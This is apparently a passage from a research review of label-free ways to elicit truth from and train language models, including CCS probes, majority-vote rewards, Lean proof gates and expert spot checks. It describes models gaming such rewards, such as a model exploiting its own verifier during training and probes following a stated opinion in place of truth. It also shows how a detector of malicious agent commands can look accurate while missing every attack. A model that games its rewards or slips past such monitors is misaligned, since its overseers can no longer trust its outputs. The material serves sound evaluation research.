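If a method finds truth, its answers shouldn't depend on the random seed used to start its training, so disagreement between seeds is a good warning sign. In the "Banana" experiment, a user could have noticed without labels that the CCS probes gave conflicting answers. But agreement between seeds is weak evidence of truth, because probes can agree on something else. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, Farquhar and colleagues found that the probes consistently followed Alice.

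Changing the prompt can also reveal instability, but a user without labels could not tell which prompt gave the better answers.

The balance of correct answers is harder to vary, because the user doesn't know it. The user can shift it by adding questions with known answers, then see whether the method's answers to the original questions change. Both directions need testing, because the harm may appear in only one, as with the mathematics solutions.

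### Questions with no answer

Including some questions with no correct answer tests whether a method can express uncertainty. The relative confidence measure that Canavan and colleagues used is convenient because it requires only the scores and a record of which questions have answers, not the answers themselves.

A harder version would use mathematics problems with a necessary number removed, so that answerable and unanswerable questions look alike and a method can't pass just by recognizing the topic. A method that passed could still be confidently wrong about questions that do have answers.

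### Comparing with random baselines

Some of a method's accuracy may come from the model or the question format rather than the label-free objective. Comparing the method with random probes and with prompts that contain random labels shows how much. For reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing with random rewards and with rewards for correct formatting alone, and testing several model families on benchmarks newer than the models. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but most of that gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

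Comparing accuracies requires labels, but a user without any can still count how often the method and the baseline give the same answer. If they agree on 97% of the questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than 3 percentage points. The label-free training can then have improved accuracy only slightly, however well it scores on its own objective. Frequent disagreement doesn't show which of the two is better.

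### A similar task with hidden labels

The closest substitute for measuring accuracy is to run the whole procedure on a similar task whose answers are known but withheld until the end. The test task should share whatever might make the real one difficult, such as a competing feature or a large majority of safe examples. Canavan and colleagues built their datasets for this purpose, but warn that a method could pass all of them and still fail on a real task for some other reason.

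Difficulty is especially hard to match. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger. A test on a weaker model's answers would have greatly overstated how well the verifier caught a stronger model's errors.

For training rewards, Gupta and Joshi advise measuring errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. They also ask researchers to report results for the final model as well as the best one, both for each problem and on average.

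### What a little outside information adds

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. It recommends evaluating the feedback separately from the model's abilities. Even a small amount of independent evidence can help a lot, as EliCal's 1,000 labeled questions did.

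It also matters which problems get trusted labels and how often training uses a trusted checker. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments with a faulty checker, switching to a trusted checker every ten steps kept training from stalling permanently, but preventing collapse required a trusted check every two steps.

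Unreliable evidence can also be useful if it has limited influence. In another study from the survey, only 25–39% of the answers that a checking tool accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected, however, made results worse. The tool may have helped because 25% correct is better than the model's usual accuracy on hard problems.

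### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways to make label-free probes more reliable. The first, ensembling, combines many probes in the hope that at least one of the prominent features they detect is truth. Their ensembles used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components. In the version without labels, they added the probes one at a time, reversing any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on at least half the examples.

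Second, they hoped to combine label-free training with correct labels from an easier task, comparing numbers. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble by its AUROC on the easy task, so steeply that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes succeeded on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and no ensemble or mixture did well on the computer commands when almost all the training examples were safe. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to give each equal influence lowered accuracy in the test with the professor's opinion.

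Labels from an easy task may fail because they can rule out only features that vary in that task. Comparisons of numbers never mention a professor, so a probe that combines truth with the professor's opinion could get every comparison right and then answer the mathematics problems mostly according to that opinion.

### Letting a proof checker decide

In mathematics, a computer can provide independent evidence by checking every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. The model samples eight answers to a problem, and a separate system tries to prove the most common one correct in Lean. If it succeeds, samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Checking only one answer per problem keeps the amount of computation manageable.

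A failed proof attempt doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the system may have been unable to translate the problem into Lean or find a proof. Chen and colleagues therefore fall back on a vote among the remaining answers. Suppose five samples answer 17, two answer 42 and one answers 9, and the system can't prove 17. Each 42 then gets a reward of about 0.108, each 17 gets −0.002 and the 9 gets −0.204. Training no longer reinforces the unproved majority answer, but it now favors 42, which is also unproved.

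The researchers trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Answer key | Majority vote | Proof gate, 0 for all if unproved | Proof gate with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.56 | 32.64 | 33.48 | 35.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.53 | 30.92 | 30.63 | 31.85 |
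| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.90 | 41.42 | 43.23 | 43.90 |

On average, the proof gate with the fallback matched the answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, though, the averages were equal but the results on individual tests differed widely. The answer key did better on the AIME 2024 competition (18.3% vs. 13.8%), and the proof gate did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (50.0% vs. 45.1%).

Chen and colleagues tested a variant that rewards the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds. By their own formula, this is the same as plain majority voting, yet its average was 4 points lower for Qwen3-1.7B-Base (28.26) and 7 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B (34.16). They conclude that reinforcing an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but the gaps must come from an unstated difference in the setup or from variation between runs. If the cause is variation, differences of a point or two in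 the paper's table mean little.

The gate also makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as a judge. The gate accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean checks proofs very reliably, but another program first has to translate the problem, and a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't show that the original answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including formal statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

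### When checking is easier than solving

A model may be able to check answers it struggles to find. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 7 and 10. Finding 2 × 7 + 10 takes some searching, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. He et al. trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 such puzzles, rewarding a solution if the same model judged it correct when given a separate verification prompt.

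Both models became more accurate with this self-verification than with average log-probability as the reward. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own verifier, but recovered and stayed above 50%. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on answers being easier to check than to find. But the model still makes the judgment, and the quality of that judgment depended on the prompt. The pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

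For Countdown, a short program could do the same check without error. Self-verification would be more valuable on tasks that no program can check, but this experiment doesn't show how well it works there.

### How long does training last before it collapses?

Before using a confidence or agreement reward, it would help to know how far the model's confidence can be trusted in that domain. He and colleagues propose measuring this by training the model on majority-vote rewards and recording the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, when almost every reward is wrong. They call this the Model Collapse Step. A late collapse suggests that the model's initial confidence was a fairly good guide to correctness.

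In a test of seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with the answer key. The step counts form two clusters, though, so the correlation could largely reflect a difference between two groups of models.

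Calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key, although He and colleagues state that the measure requires no ground truth. The measure can help someone choose a model in a domain with known answers. Anyone who applies the result to a domain without known answers is assuming that the model's confidence is equally trustworthy there.

### How many answers should experts check?

Experts can sometimes check a few answers even when they can't label a whole dataset. Suppose a method would be acceptable at 90% accuracy but not at 75%. The table shows how often a simple rule would lead to the wrong decision if the experts checked a random sample without making mistakes.

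| Answers checked | Accept the method if at most this many are wrong | Chance of accepting a 75% method | Chance of rejecting a 90% method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 23% | 13% |
| 40 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 11 | 4% | 4% |

About 70 checked answers are therefore enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Expert mistakes would raise that number. If the experts misjudged 10% of yes-or-no questions at random, a 90% method would appear 82% accurate and a 75% method 70% accurate, reducing the gap from 15 points to 12.

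A random sample is much less useful for finding rare errors. Suppose 1% of an AI agent's command sequences are malicious and a detector marks every sequence as safe. The detector is 99% accurate and would almost certainly pass the test with 70 answers, despite missing every malicious sequence. There is a 49% chance that the sample would contain no malicious sequences. Experts would have to check 299 random sequences to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious sequence.

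Estimating how many attacks the detector catches takes far more work. To tell a detector that catches 90% of malicious sequences from one that catches 75%, experts would need about 70 malicious examples, and finding that many would mean checking roughly 7,000 random sequences. They could save effort by checking only the sequences where different versions of the method disagree, but they would miss any attack that every version marks as safe. They could also plant attacks, but this would test only the kinds they had thought of.

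The table lists each objective with its main false solution and the check most likely to expose it.

| Objective | Main false way to satisfy it | Most informative check |
|---|---|---|
| CCS loss or PCA on contrast pairs | Track another prominent feature | Plant a feature at random and count the matches |
| Mutual information of a prompt | Sort questions by an irrelevant property | Compare the answers with suspected properties and a few known answers |
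| Mutual predictability of labels | Follow a coherent but wrong rule | Run the method on a similar task with hidden labels |
| Majority-vote reward | Give every question the same answer or repeat a shared error | Prove or calculate some of the majority answers independently |
| Certainty reward | Produce very short or repetitive text | Have experts check outputs from the final model |
| Reconstruction of an activation | Use false details or private wording | Change single claims and test them with a separately trained reconstructor |
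| Peer prediction | Report something else that all the peers know | Include known questions on which the peers probably share a misconception |
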